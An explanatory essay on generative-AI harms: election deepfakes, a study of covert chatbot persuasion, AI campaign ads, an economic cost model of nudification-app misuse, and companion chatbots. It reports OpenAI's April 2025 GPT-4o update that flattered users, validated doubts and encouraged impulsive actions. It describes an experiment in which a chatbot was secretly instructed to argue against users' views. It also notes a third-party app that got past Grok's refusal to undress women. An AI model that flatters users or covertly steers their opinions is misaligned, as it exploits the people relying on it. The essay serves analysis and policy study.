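It is too early to know what the European ban will achieve. It may mainly stop casual users, such as a 14-year-old who would download an app but wouldn't install an image model on a computer and learn to run it, as a committed offender still can.

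### Election deepfakes up to 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases from the 2024 elections in a database kept by the magazine WIRED to find out what people used election deepfakes for. They first asked whether someone had used AI to deceive. They counted a fake video of a candidate speaking as deceptive, but not parody, openly labelled uses or chatbot errors.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. The most common such use was in campaigning. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI, the apparent aim was to improve their own material. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists had AI presenters read the news to avoid government punishment.

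For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to hire a video editor, a voice actor or someone good with Photoshop to make something similar without AI. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. Four of the 39 were scams that used politicians' faces to take people's money, which leaves 35 cases of political deception in a year of elections around the world.

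In the best-known of these cases, a robocall in New Hampshire used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to tell people not to vote in the state's primary. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. The call could work only on someone who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them to stay home. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million under rules that apply to robocalls whether or not they use AI.

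People who wanted to mislead voters often didn't use AI. Someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Researchers call such conventional edits cheap fakes. The News Literacy Project, an educational charity, counted false claims about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content.

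This evidence has weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan were testing their own prediction, and they judged intent and estimated costs themselves. WIRED's list contained only cases that someone had noticed; another list, from the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries, though it covered a longer period. The cost of copying one fake is also a poor guide to the cost of making a thousand, each in a different dialect. But the finding on cost does not depend much on the size of the list. If even the year's most notorious fakes were cheap to make by older methods, the lack of AI had not been holding political liars back.

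The strongest possible example of a deepfake changing an election is Slovakia's vote in September 2023. Two days before the election, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig it. The recording was hard to rebut because it appeared during the quiet period before the vote, when Slovak media may not report on the campaign. Šimečka's party finished second.

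Nobody has established how many votes the recording changed. Smer won by about five percentage points, or roughly 150,000 votes. To produce that lead on its own, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people from Šimečka's party to Smer, or persuade about 150,000 of his supporters to stay at home. That seems unlikely for a recording that was two days old, but a smaller effect is quite possible and could decide a closer race.

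Raza concludes that there is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024. That is true, but such an effect can rarely be documented, because voters don't record which video changed their minds. The lack of a proven case is therefore weaker evidence than the fact that the known fakes were few, easy to imitate and usually exposed quickly.

### The demand argument

Demand is how many people want a given output or use, and how strongly. The demand argument explains why deepfakes produced more sexual abuse than election fraud by comparing what deepfake makers want with what getting it requires.

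Many people want a sexual image of a particular person. They may want it for their own gratification, to humiliate a former partner, to amuse their friends or to extort money. Before AI, most of this demand went unmet because no such image existed and making a convincing fake took skill.

A single sexual deepfake is enough to do harm, even if it deceives no one and few people see it. An image shared within one school class can make a girl's life miserable. The person who made it has what he wanted as soon as the image exists or his friends have seen it.

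After someone makes a political deepfake to win an election, voters still have to see it and believe it, and enough of them have to change what they do to affect the result.

Suppose two million people vote and one candidate leads by 40,000. A fake video about her reaches 200,000 voters, and 60,000 of them believe it. Of those, 40,000 were already going to vote against her. If one in twenty of the other 20,000 switches to her opponent, she loses 1,000 voters and her lead falls to 38,000. These numbers are invented, and a fake that did better at every stage could matter in a close race. But failure at any one stage makes the whole effort pointless, which is not true of a fake nude.

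The voters who are easiest to fool with a deepfake tend to be those whose votes it is least likely to change. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people seek out claims that fit what they already think and are less sceptical of them. A fake about a candidate is therefore most readily believed by people who already hate him. These people have plenty of other material, such as real clips out of context, misleading edits and rumours, and a new deepfake competes with all of it for their attention.

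The demand for sexual deepfakes comes from the people who make them. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account of politics, the demand for misinformation comes from its audience, which wants a great deal of it. Low demand for political lies therefore doesn't explain why sexual deepfakes spread more. AI made the most difference where people wanted something they had not been able to get, such as fake nudes of a particular classmate, whereas political lies were already plentiful.

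The argument also applies to fraud. A scammer with a cloned voice needs to fool only one person for a few minutes, and gets paid if it works. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four scams in their sample for similar reasons, noting that a more convincing video could make a real difference to a scam.

Kapoor and Narayanan think their claim applies best to polarized countries with close races, where the main parties are equally good at reaching voters and people already get as much partisan material as they want. It may apply less well to a local election with little press coverage, or to a new party that few voters have an opinion about.

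Deepfakes can also do political harm without changing votes, which this argument leaves out. Politicians can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, an advantage that Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend. Sexual abuse and political harm also overlap when someone makes a sexual deepfake of a prominent woman to drive her out of public life, as the case of Rana Ayyub suggests.

### An experiment on reach and persuasion

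Chatbots offer a way to test how much the difficulty of reaching people matters. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer objections and adapt to the person it is talking to, so it ought to be the more dangerous persuader. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide political persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it.

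AI does very well at the second step, once a conversation is under way. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind. The AI systems beat world championship debaters, even when the debaters had picked their topics and prepared in advance. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Judging by these results alone, chatbots would seem to be a serious threat to elections.

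But in these experiments, people talk to the persuader because the researchers have arranged it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that arrangement. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it before the experiment began.

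The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's view, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

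Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from no effect, but a more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a slight shift. On that measure, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert persuasion.

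This was in large part because the covert arguments seldom reached anyone. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and had picked basic income because it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, 40 percent of the group never saw a mention of basic income in the eight weeks.

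Limited reach explains only part of the gap between the covert and open conversations. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument on the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect on the whole group by 0.51 gives a rough estimate of the effect on those people. The result is about twice the original figure, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion also received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change any more.

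So the covert messages were weak as well as rare. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The chatbot could not have argued much more forcefully without users noticing, and even so, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Timing also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier.

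Chatbots would probably find it harder to sway votes than views on basic income, on which many Americans have no firm opinion. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. Users asked for advice on how to vote in about one conversation in ten thousand. But a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just giving it instructions, and could keep trying to influence users for years. Velez and colleagues note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

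The experiment tested text from a chatbot, not fake video, so it supports the demand argument only indirectly. It shows that a chatbot can persuade better than human experts in an arranged conversation and still achieve very little when people are free to talk about something else. People on social media are also free to ignore a deepfake of a candidate, and a deepfake can't reply when a viewer has doubts.

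Evidence from outside experiments supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if a technology this persuasive worked in the real world, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can get it, but he finds no evidence of them. A successful covert campaign might leave no evidence, so this is weaker support than the experiment.

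### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The growth in political use of AI in 2026 seems at first to contradict the demand argument. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections, according to a count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

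The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, produces the most detailed public tally of AI campaign ads. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how the group follows news reports, searches for ads with an AI disclaimer and watches for AI visuals in the ads it already monitors. The group then uses an advertising company's estimates of what each ad cost to air. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, gives the group's totals up to 11 October.

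| Total reported in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on those ads |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | over $137 million |

The true number of ads is probably higher, since editors can use AI in ways viewers wouldn't notice. The increase since 2024 looks so large partly because the group found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads that year, and almost any serious use would have been many times that.

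The $187 million in spending also doesn't measure how much deception took place. It counts what sponsors paid to air any ad made at least partly with AI. An ad that used AI only for a stock shot of two people shaking hands is counted at its full cost, just like one built around an invented speech.

Some of the ads did show real people saying things they had never said. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, released an ad in which an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue about God and gender that Talarico never gave. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI ads mocking Talarico. In one, which PolitiFact describes as lifelike, he seems to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him.

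It is hard to say whether these ads are deceptive. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's rules, a false video of a candidate speaking would count as deception but parody would not, and an ad with a crayon and a Bible has elements of both. A viewer may see that the scene is a joke and still conclude that Talarico holds roughly those views. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that false claims in an ad can influence even voters who recognize that AI made it.

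Disclosure would help, but more than 70 percent of the AI ads in the October tally carried no notice of AI use, and no federal rule requires one. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Texas bill on disclosure passed the state's House in 2025 but stalled in its Senate.

The ads show that political actors do have a use for deepfakes, contrary to one simple version of the demand argument. Campaigns want cheap video, including video that ridicules an opponent, and they can get around the problem of reach by buying airtime. The 220 ads in the October tally cost an average of more than $600,000 each to promote, about a thousand times what Kapoor and Narayanan thought it would cost to make a typical election fake by hand. Getting a video in front of voters therefore remained by far the larger expense.

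Airing an AI attack ad doesn't ensure that it persuades voters. Ordinary campaign ads have small effects on what voters think of a candidate, and Velez and colleagues compare their own slight result to those effects. An AI ad would have to work much better than a conventional one to have more than a small effect. It might even work worse. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire and says that Americans distrust AI.

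So the rise in political use doesn't show a matching rise in successful deception, and the main argument still holds. But the threat differs from the one described before 2024, when warnings focused on forgers who would hide their identity and hope that voters believed the fake. In 2026 many of the fakes came from candidates and their allies, who openly paid to air them. Detection software does little to stop campaigns that don't mind being found out. Rules about disclosure, or about fakes that show real candidates saying things they never said, would address what these campaigns are doing.

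A campaign also wronged Talarico by using his face and voice to say things he had never said, even if every voter saw through it and whatever the result of the election. The women in the 2017 videos were wronged in a similar way, although Talarico had a campaign of his own through which to respond.

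## Cost and ease: how cheap tools change who causes harm

Easier tools help explain when sexual deepfakes reached schools. In late 2017, a person who wanted to make one needed many pictures of the victim's face, a suitable video, and the patience to train the software. By 2023, a single photo and an internet connection were enough. Some teenagers presumably wanted fake nudes of their classmates before then, but it was in 2023 that girls in Australia, Brazil, Italy, South Korea and elsewhere began to find out that boys they knew had made them, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

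Misusing a system takes money, time and skill, and carries a risk of punishment. When these barriers fall, more people cause harm, and they are often different people from those who did so before.

### A model from the economics of crime

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in another way. On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose from crime, not in their basic motives.

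A simplified version of the model puts everything in money. Let b be the benefit of the act to the person, c what it costs him in money, time and effort, p the probability of punishment, and s the size of the punishment. He acts if b is greater than c + p × s. If N people have a motive and each act does an amount of harm h, then:

**expected harm = N × (share of people for whom b > c + p × s) × h**

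The benefit can be something other than money, such as admiration from an online forum, and the cost can include a guilty conscience.

### The same price cut in two groups

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that benefits follow an exponential distribution, so most people would gain little from the act and a few would gain a lot. Ignoring punishment for now, if the average benefit is m and the cost is c, the share of people whose benefit exceeds the cost is e^(−c/m), where e is about 2.718. With an average benefit of $10 and a cost of $100, that share is e^(−10), or about 0.000045, so about 45 people in a million would act.

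The table compares those million people with 100 actors, such as criminal gangs or hostile governments, for whom an attack is worth $1 million on average.

| Cost of acting | Expected acts, 1,000,000 people with a mean benefit of $10 | Expected acts, 100 actors with a mean benefit of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 0.005 |
| $1 million | 0 | 37 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 90 |
| $100 | 45 | 100 |
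| $10 | 368,000 | 100 |
| $1 | 905,000 | 100 |

When the cost falls from $100 to $1, petty misuse grows 20,000-fold, although nobody has become more malicious. Most of the new offenders are only weakly motivated, since about 59 percent of those who act at $1 would not have acted at $10. The price cut makes no difference to the 100 powerful actors, because practically all of them would have acted at $100 anyway. So cheap tools multiply petty misuse first. By Clark's account, OpenAI's team in 2019 pictured an attacker much like itself, so it was wrongly focused on powerful actors instead of petty misusers.

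If an attack costs $10 million, the chance that even one of the powerful actors attacks is about 1 in 220. At $5 million the expected number of attacks is 0.67, and at $100,000 it is about 90. If each attack does $1 billion of damage, halving the cost from $10 million to $5 million raises the expected damage from about $4.5 million to more than $670 million, but there is still an even chance that nobody attacks. This kind of catastrophe can therefore be absent from the record until the cost of an attack has fallen a long way, and may then quickly become common.

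The model probably understates the effect of cheap tools on petty misuse. It counts each person once, but someone who can make a fake nude for a few cents may make dozens. It also treats the number of people with a motive as fixed, but advertising can give the idea to people who had never considered it. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. On the other hand, many people would refuse to make such an image at any price, and an exponential curve with a mean of $10 includes few such people.

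### What it costs to make a fake nude

Image generators that anyone could download and modify made it much easier to create images of a particular person. Users adapt them with a LoRA, a small add-on file that lets a model reproduce that person's face or body. Twenty photographs can be enough to make one, according to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026). The user still has to install the software, find the right model and learn how to run it.

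Medeiros and colleagues studied 282,154 comments posted from June to November 2025 in a 4chan community devoted to sexual deepfakes. In 17,702 of them, someone asked other users to make an image. Only 62 of these requests got a public reply that contained the image or offered the means to make it. Other users may have answered some requests privately, and the software that classified the comments missed some replies. But the gap between requests and replies is so wide that many people evidently wanted images they couldn't make themselves.

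People no longer need technical skill to make a fake nude image, because nudification apps only require them to upload a photo and the operator runs the model. Operators get the underlying models for free because they are open source (Fortune, 2023). *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 200 services that let people without technical knowledge produce a nude image within minutes.

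In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and abuse, found 181 websites that could turn a photo of a real person into a sexual image or video (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). The sites typically give away one to five images, so someone who wants a single picture of a classmate often pays nothing. After that, they charge 10 to 50 cents per image, or $9.99 to $19.99 for a monthly subscription.

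The 181 sites drew about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest drew 9 million. These figures don't show how many people made fake nudes, because the list includes face-swapping and photo-editing tools that also have innocent uses, and someone who visited three sites may be counted three times. A 2023 investigation by the analysis company Graphika found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers, so the number of known sites has grown much faster than their audience. Indicator's figures also suggest slow growth, since visits to ten leading sites rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025, to more than 10 million a month. The model would predict something like this, because once the price is close to zero, nearly everyone who wants to use the tool already can, and a further price cut brings in few new people.

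Phone apps reached more people. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos, down to a bikini or less. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times. The apps had earned $117 million, or about 17 cents per download, and Apple and Google took a share. Many of these apps have other uses, so most of the downloads, and possibly most of the revenue, may have had nothing to do with nudity.

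Nudification sites pay people to find them customers. One claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40 percent of each sale. If that is true, the sales came to at least $6.5 million. Ordinary users can also earn free images by recruiting others. On six Reddit forums about sexual AI images, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a nudification app, and two-thirds of them contained a referral link. These rewards make the tools cheaper for recruiters and easier for newcomers to find.

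Cheaper tools seem to have changed who the victims are as well as who the offenders are. On 4chan, where users mostly run their own models, 6,098 comments asked for images of celebrities and only 190 for images of private individuals. The community's shared guides linked to LoRAs of 141 famous women. In the school cases, the offenders used apps on girls they knew. People with technical skill may have been more interested in actresses, while the apps gave the same ability to people with a grudge or a crush. The 4chan numbers may exaggerate this difference, because some experienced users take their more extreme material to private groups. But the ability to make fakes easily has clearly spread well beyond hobbyists, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, describes the remaining barrier as "remarkably low".

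### Misuse in 2023 and early 2024

Other kinds of misuse also turned out to need little skill. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, examined 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people exploited what the systems could already do rather than attacking the systems themselves. Most of the cases required minimal technical expertise. Only two of the attacks on AI models were real, and the rest were demonstrations or tests by researchers.

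The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27 percent of cases), to make money from products and services (21 percent) and to commit fraud (18 percent). The second group included services that sold fake nudes and people who filled Amazon with low-quality AI-written books. Many of the methods, such as forgery and impersonation, were much older than generative AI. Marchal and colleagues concluded that AI had "altered the costs and incentives" of manipulating information and drawn in a wider range of people, many without technical training.

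Only about 6 percent of the cases involved harassment, but that share is a poor measure of how common harassment was. The sample included articles from the news site 404 Media, which pointed out that one of its stories was about one person who had made 53,190 sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Reports can also miss attacks on AI models, which often leave no visible trace. The nine-in-ten figure is good evidence that early misuse didn't depend on expert hackers, but it doesn't describe misuse in 2026.

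### Marginal risk

A cheap tool adds little harm if people could already do the same thing just as cheaply. A tool's marginal risk is the harm it adds, which in the cost model is the expected harm with the tool minus the expected harm without it. Who Targets Me's *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* relies partly on this idea when it argues that campaigns could generally use other tools to do whatever AI could do.

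*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging how much harm is added by open models, which anyone can download and run. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models, and what defences already exist. The next two steps are to look for evidence that open models make things worse and to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added harm. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered all six.

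Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for security flaws in software, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual deepfakes, with few plausible defences. People had long made these in Photoshop, but open models could be adapted to a specific person and then used by someone with no expertise. The models also ran on ordinary laptops, where users could easily get around any safeguards.

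The comparison explains why two uses of similar technology can deserve different treatment. But how much misuse a tool adds depends on the baseline. In the invented example, an app that cuts the cost of petty misuse from $2 to $1 adds about 86,000 acts, an increase of roughly a tenth. If the baseline is instead a cost of $100, the app accounts for nearly all of the 905,000 acts. Developers who compare their product with last month's competitors can therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk, even when the industry as a whole has created a large one.

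A similar problem affects rare catastrophes. Suppose five new tools each cut the cost of the large attack by $1 million, so that together they lower it from $10 million to $5 million. Each tool raises the expected number of attacks by less than 0.5, but together they multiply it by about 150. An evaluator who looked at the tools one at a time could approve all of them.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure has other limits. It covers only known risks, so it would not have revealed a harm nobody had thought of. It doesn't weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits. And it can show that model developers and social media companies need to act together, but it can't make them do so.

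The answer can also change after a model's release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can later retrain an open model in ways that weaken its protections, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if those protections fail. It adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. The low rating for finding security flaws applied to the models of early 2024 and was based on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

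### Making misuse more expensive again

Governments and companies can raise the cost of misuse after it has fallen. The model suggests that even an imperfect barrier can prevent a lot of petty harm. In the invented example, raising the cost from $1 to $10 cuts the number of acts from 905,000 to 368,000, although anyone determined enough can still pay. The same barrier would stop none of the 100 powerful actors.

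The effect of closing a service depends on the price of the cheapest option left. If a regulator closes an app that costs $1 and a rival costs $2, the number of acts falls by only about a tenth. This is the main difficulty with closing nudification services one by one. Lakatos, an investigator who reviewed 85 nudification websites for Indicator in July 2025, called the industry "remarkably resilient" to shutdowns. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed that year, but Clothoff, one of the best-known nudification sites, had 1.98 million visits in October, more than twice its monthly average earlier in the year.

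App stores seem to have had more success. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps after the January 2026 investigation. For a follow-up report, *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the top results. About 40 percent of the apps it tested could still show a woman nude or scantily clad, and the stores ran ads for some of them. Apple then removed 15 more apps and Google removed seven. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched in June 2026 for terms that had returned many such apps in March, it found none.

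This probably stops some impulsive users, who would have searched their phone's app store for an obvious word. It doesn't remove photo editors that can do the same thing under a harmless name. It also doesn't affect the websites, which get about half their visits from people who go straight to the address and another quarter from search engines.

Filters inside the tools can work too. X had its restrictions on Grok in place by 14 January 2026. The institute counted more than 428,000 public requests to Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and the start of April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Thousands of people were still asking, so the demand had not gone away. Some of the decline may reflect fading publicity, since requests peaked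 when news coverage was heaviest.

People can also get around a filter on one product by using another. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app, it refused to undress women. But another app, which its developer said used Grok to generate images, turned a photo of a woman in a sweatshirt into a topless picture of her. The developer said he hadn't known this was possible and tightened the settings. Two other apps that had produced nudes in January would now undress people only down to a bikini.

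Payment companies could in principle make selling sexual deepfakes unprofitable. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to cut off the sellers, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Many sites have found ways around such controls. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that some sites' card-payment buttons led to a cryptocurrency transaction, and that other sites accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These workarounds must cost the operators money, but images still sell for cents, and there is little sign that customers pay more.

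The companies that keep the websites running may have more power over them. About three-quarters of the 181 sites relied on either Cloudflare or Vercel to deliver their pages, and many of the sites share owners. If both companies refused to serve them, much of the industry would go offline at once. The institute expects operators would quickly move to other providers unless those providers refused them too.

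Evidence from the forums shows some effects of such measures and how people adapt to them. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, removed models of real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan comments about models and other resources rose briefly in July and August, which suggests that some of the sharing moved there. But one user complained that since the ban he could not find LoRAs of two celebrities he wanted, so for him at least they had become harder to get. On Reddit, mentions of the most-promoted nudification app fell sharply after October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to cancel users' rewards. Some users switched to other apps. The study doesn't show whether either change reduced the number of images people made.

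Criminal penalties work through the other part of the cost, p × s. Suppose users in the invented example face a 1 percent chance of a $500 fine. This adds $5 to the $1 cost, and the number of acts falls from 905,000 to about 549,000. Doubling either the fine or the chance of paying it would cut the number to about 333,000. In practice, the two changes may not deter equally. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence. In his model, this implies that offenders tend to like risk.

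The 4chan users whom Medeiros and colleagues studied didn't seem to think punishment was likely. When one asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new American law for their posts, another said no and added that people still posted celebrity deepfakes every day. If offenders believe the chance of punishment is close to zero, a longer sentence does little to deter them. But some experienced users said they had moved to private groups on an encrypted messaging app to avoid the law, which makes their material harder for both newcomers and the police to find.

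Britain has gone further. Creating such images has been a crime there since February 2026, and an act passed that April made it a crime to supply nudification tools. The law against suppliers may be hard to enforce. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could identify only 14 companies behind the 181 sites. One of the busiest sites was registered in Belize and in England, its addresses there included a residential one in Norwich, and its terms of service specified Estonian law.

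## Ordinary use: how companion chatbots cause harm without an attacker

An ordinary-use harm arises when people use a product as offered, with no attacker and no malfunction. Suppose a lonely student talks to a chatbot every evening. He breaks no rules, nobody has tampered with the chatbot, and it answers him kindly, as its developers hoped. If he comes to prefer it to his friends and loses touch with them, he suffers an ordinary-use harm. Making misuse harder can't prevent this kind of harm, because it involves no misuse.

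A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. Replika, which opened to the public in 2017, gives each user a personal companion. Character.AI, which followed in 2022, lets users talk to many invented characters. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some people also use it as a companion.

A threat model that starts with attackers would leave out the student, because nobody wants to hurt him. A search for malfunctions would miss him too, since each reply may be accurate and polite, and the damage comes from the habit. Blocking his account, a common response to misuse, would punish the victim. Becker's model of crime doesn't fit either, because it assumes that one person gains and another gets hurt. The student both gains and gets hurt, and he feels the benefit long before the harm. He may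 rate the chatbot highly and keep renewing his subscription while his life gets worse, so the company's measures of success could improve.

### Warnings about attachment to chatbots

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned that even brief contact with such a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Sherry Turkle later argued that machines appealed to people partly because they seemed to offer company without the demands of friendship.

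Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied similar concerns to language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). In their example, an anxious user wants therapy or a friend, and the chatbot falsely replies that it is a qualified therapist. They warned that people might credit a human-like chatbot with empathy and trust it too much, even if they knew it was a machine. They called this an anticipated risk and said it needed more analysis. A shorter version of their taxonomy, published in 2022, also included this risk.

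In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested that realistic conversations with chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a model it had added to ChatGPT that May, describes signs of attachment during early testing. Some users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by remarking that it was their last day together. OpenAI wrote that such relationships might reduce people's need for human contact, which could help lonely people but affect healthy relationships. It also noted that a model that remembered personal details could encourage dependence.

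None of these warnings could have stopped the release of GPT-4o under OpenAI's rules for severe risks, which covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people to find out whether the model's voice could change their political preferences. On emotional reliance, it reported a few remarks by testers and said it intended to study the matter further.

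OpenAI still wasn't using that research in release decisions the following spring, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but a model can answer such questions well and still encourage a user to depend on it.

### Training on user approval

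Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it comes partly from how developers train the model. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then responds to many prompts, and the developer scores each answer using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. Training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well.

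People often like answers that agree with them, so it matters how much weight user approval gets relative to quality. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 percent and approval for 20 percent, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though the developer never asked for flattery and still gives quality more weight.

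### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o with several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

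The model did well on OpenAI's usual behaviour tests, but none of them specifically tested for sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

The user trial was a poor check because OpenAI had added users' approval to the model's training signals and then tested whether users approved. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests would do well in both the training and the trial.

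OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI also said it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier.

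The episode is good evidence of how ordinary product development can produce a harmful chatbot. It doesn't show how many people were harmed in those few days, and the update can't explain the best-known cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April, before the release. Allan Brooks spent weeks in a delusional conversation with ChatGPT in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. If sycophancy contributed to these cases, it must have come from other versions of the model.

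### Memory, persona and long conversations

A chatbot that remembers a user's life and keeps a consistent manner can start to seem like a particular person. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users reacted as if a friend had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, describes a user who called the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o it was no longer Rui. Others compared using the new model to meeting a stranger.

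Companies can hurt users who are attached to a chatbot by changing it as well as by leaving it alone. For example, removing a sycophantic model may protect future users but distress those already attached to it.

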